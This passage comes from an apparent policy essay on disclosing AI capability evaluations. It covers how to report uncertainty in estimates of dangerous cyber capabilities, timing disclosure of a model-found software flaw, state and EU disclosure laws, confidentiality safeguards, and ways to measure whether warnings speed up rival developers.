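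An evaluator could also run a separate test for each developer and give each one only its own result. Developers would then have better information without all sharing the same error. In the running example this lowers the loss to 0.20, though it would cost far more than one report. Morris and Shin (2007) studied a related idea, in which several reports each reach only part of the audience. According to Hüning and Meub's summary, readers rely less on such reports as the number of reports grows, but there is a trade-off with precision.

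Publishing only industry totals protects companies that report honestly. It might have kept stronger banks from shunning government loans in 1932, when newspapers printed the borrowers' names. Totals work badly when the industry is small. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. An average can also hide the one result that matters. If five models complete 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 70% of test break-ins, the average is 25%, and readers can't tell that one model completed 70%. "One of five models completed more than half" is a better summary, though rivals would learn from it that someone has reached that level.

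### First case: how close is a dangerous capability?

Suppose an outside evaluator estimates that the best models are 12 months from being able to break into well-defended networks without human help. Random error alone would typically put the estimate off by a factor of two, and bias in the choice of tasks raises that to three, so the true figure could easily be 4 months or 36. Existing public opinion is typically off by a factor of four.

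The main readers are leading developers, with β = 4 and r = 0.55, and regulators, with β = 1 and r = 0.3. All four values are assumptions. The table gives each group's expected loss, in squared doublings, when r* = 0.

| Reader | No new report | Report that explains the possible bias | Report that gives only the random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Regulators | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

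How the evaluator describes the uncertainty in its estimate matters more than whether it publishes the estimate. A report that fully describes the estimate's error is very useful to regulators and slightly useful to developers, but the same estimate without that description harms both groups because they trust it too much.

Rivals would also look for signs of who is ahead. The evaluator can estimate the date without naming the leading model, so it has little reason to publish each company's scores with the estimate. But regulators need those scores, because they may have to act against one company.

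The evaluator might also wait for a second estimate. Repeating the same tasks would raise the report's precision only from 0.4 to 0.5, but using different tasks with independent bias would raise it to 0.8. That could justify waiting a month when the estimate is 12 months, but the same wait would be reckless if the estimate were two months.

The evaluator should brief regulators immediately, allow a month for a test with different tasks, and then publish the pooled estimate with its full range in the headline. If companies or newspapers repeat the central figure without the range, the evaluator should correct them publicly.

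### Second case: a software flaw that a model found

Suppose a developer's model finds a serious flaw in a widely used mail server, and engineers confirm that it isn't a false positive. The developer still has to decide which facts about the flaw to share with which readers, and when.

Instructions for exploiting a software flaw should go only to the people who maintain the software. Once there is a patch to install, users need to know that the flaw exists. The developer can publish a hash of its report on the first day.

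Rough arithmetic shows why publication of the details should wait. If 1,000 organizations run the software now and 400 will still be unpatched in a month, publishing today exposes all 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that attackers find the flaw themselves during the month, waiting exposes at most 460 on average. The case for waiting weakens as patching slows, because each further month protects fewer organizations and gives attackers more time. A fixed deadline, like the 135 days Anthropic set for its Mythos findings, also gives maintainers a reason to hurry.

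The remaining fact is that an AI model found the flaw. The developer can disclose this when the patch comes out, because in December 2026 rivals already know that models can find such flaws. Before April 2026, they would have learned much more from the same disclosure. A developer whose model can do something that no model has done before should tell a coordinator immediately, but hold back the public claim until defenders have had time to use the model.

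### How the present rules compare

The same questions can be put to the disclosure laws, duty by duty. The risk ratings below are judgments.

| Duty | Who reads it | Risk of overreaction | Risk of pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (California, New York, Illinois) | Anyone | Moderate, if developers copy one another's danger thresholds | Low |
| Reports with new models (the same states) | Anyone | Moderate, because summaries may omit the error | Low after a general release, high after a restricted one |
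| Audit reports (Illinois) | Anyone, with redactions | Moderate, if readers take compliance for safety | Low |
| Incident reports (all three states and the EU code) | Officials | Low | Low unless they leak |
| Internal-use summaries (all three states) | Officials | Low | Low unless they leak |
| Full model reports (EU code) | The EU's AI Office | Low | Low unless they leak |

California's split between public and confidential duties mostly makes sense. A developer must publish its report on or before the day it deploys a model. After a general release, rivals can test the model, so the report adds little to what they can learn. Rivals can't test models that stay inside the company, and the state keeps the findings on those models confidential.

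The publication requirement works least well for restricted releases. Under the text in AGORA, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a powerful model to a few dozen organizations to fix their own software probably counts. If it does, the developer must publish a summary of the model's catastrophic risks, which competitors can read even though most of them can't try the model. The developer can redact parts of the summary, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the full text for five years.

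The act lists what the report must summarise, including the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't mention margins of error or possible bias. Given how much the account of the error mattered in the first case, requiring the report to cover both would probably be the easiest way to improve the law.

A different risk with Illinois's audits is that readers may mistake a company's compliance with its own framework for safety, much as people were falsely reassured when the bank Dexia passed a stress test. Auditors could say in the first line of each report that compliance does not mean the company is safe.

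California's yearly summary of incidents is an industry total. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. There are so few large developers that readers may be able to match the anonymised incidents to companies. A count of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the law leaves out most incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

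### Does confidentiality just protect companies and officials?

The main objection is that a company can call a finding dangerous when it is merely embarrassing, and a regulator can use confidentiality to hide its own inaction. Recent lawmaking gives this objection some support. Amendments to California's bill made internal-use findings confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly analysis. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was later dropped from the law after months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

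Confidentiality also weakens the enforcement that remains, because journalists can't check reports they can't see. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A secure, confidential channel can address much of this, but more than one body should be able to read the reports. California lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. But neither that provision nor the duty to publish yearly totals mentions the summaries of internal-use risk, so the most sensitive findings may have the fewest readers.

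People who know that a report is false or incomplete also need protection from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law gives outside evaluators none. An evaluator that notices a developer's summary omits a bad result could lose its contract for saying so.

Outsiders also need to see whether the channel works. The office could keep a public register with the date of each report, a hash of its contents and the date officials responded. It could release the contents after a fixed period unless someone renews the restriction with reasons. Outsiders could then see whether many reports were going unanswered without learning what the reports contained.

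These measures resemble several remedies that Ezell and Bucknall list for companies that hide risks, including outside assessments, protection for people who report, and limits on confidentiality. They don't remove the objection entirely, because if a regulator lacks the power or the will to act, publication is still the better choice for any finding that doesn't directly help attackers.

### Checking for harm after release

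Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* suggests several ways to find out whether a warning led to pursuit, but doesn't carry them out. They all depend on records made before the warning.

The most direct way to check whether a warning sped up rival developers is to compare what they did after it with what they had already planned. Each large developer could give an auditor a sealed schedule every quarter, listing the starting dates of its training runs, the computing power it has reserved and its expected releases. After one developer published a warning, the auditor would check whether the others had moved any dates earlier. Without these schedules, a release a week after a warning doesn't show that the warning hastened it, because the developer may have planned the release for months.

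The auditor would also have to separate defensive moves from faster research. Opening a security tool to more hospitals after a warning is a defensive move, which the warning was meant to prompt, while starting a larger training run six weeks early is faster research. To avoid bias, the people who classify the moves shouldn't know which ones came after a warning.

A single warning will rarely show whether publishing did harm, because schedules often change anyway. If starting dates normally move by about six weeks in either direction, and a warning brings them forward by two weeks on average, an analyst would need around 70 independent warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Evaluators that publish often could learn faster by choosing at random which non-urgent reports to release now and which to hold for a month.

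Overreaction is easier to measure. An evaluator can ask developers to estimate the danger and state their planned level of safeguards, both before and after releasing a report. Suppose a developer's own tests put the danger at 20, the report puts it at 40, and the developer then raises its safeguards from 20 to 31. The safeguards have moved 11 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the developer has given the report a weight of 0.55. The evaluator can compare that with the weight justified by the report's precision. Closer agreement among developers isn't enough to show success, since they may now share a mistake.

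The laws' different starting dates allow another comparison, but a weak one. The leading developers operate in all three states, so each law applies to all of them at once, leaving no similar group to compare them with. Companies just below the $500 million revenue threshold are exempt from some duties, but there are few of them and they differ from the leaders in other ways. Developers may also change their behaviour before a law takes effect, as banks did once they expected newspapers to print their names.

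Researchers could learn more from cases where reporting changed from voluntary to compulsory, because in Ding's main example the rival speeds up after every compulsory warning but after only some voluntary ones. They would need to check whether the new rule also changed which tests developers ran.

They would also need to match public warnings with confidential test logs. In the same example, a log of 100 dangerous findings would contain 70 from advanced developers and 30 from others. About 13 of the 70 and 8 of the 30 would lead to public warnings. About 60% of the warnings would therefore come from advanced developers, and that share could stay the same even if rivals started to speed up more often. The log would also show which developers had found danger but issued no public warning. California's quarterly summaries could serve this purpose only if they listed every test, including those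 that found no danger.
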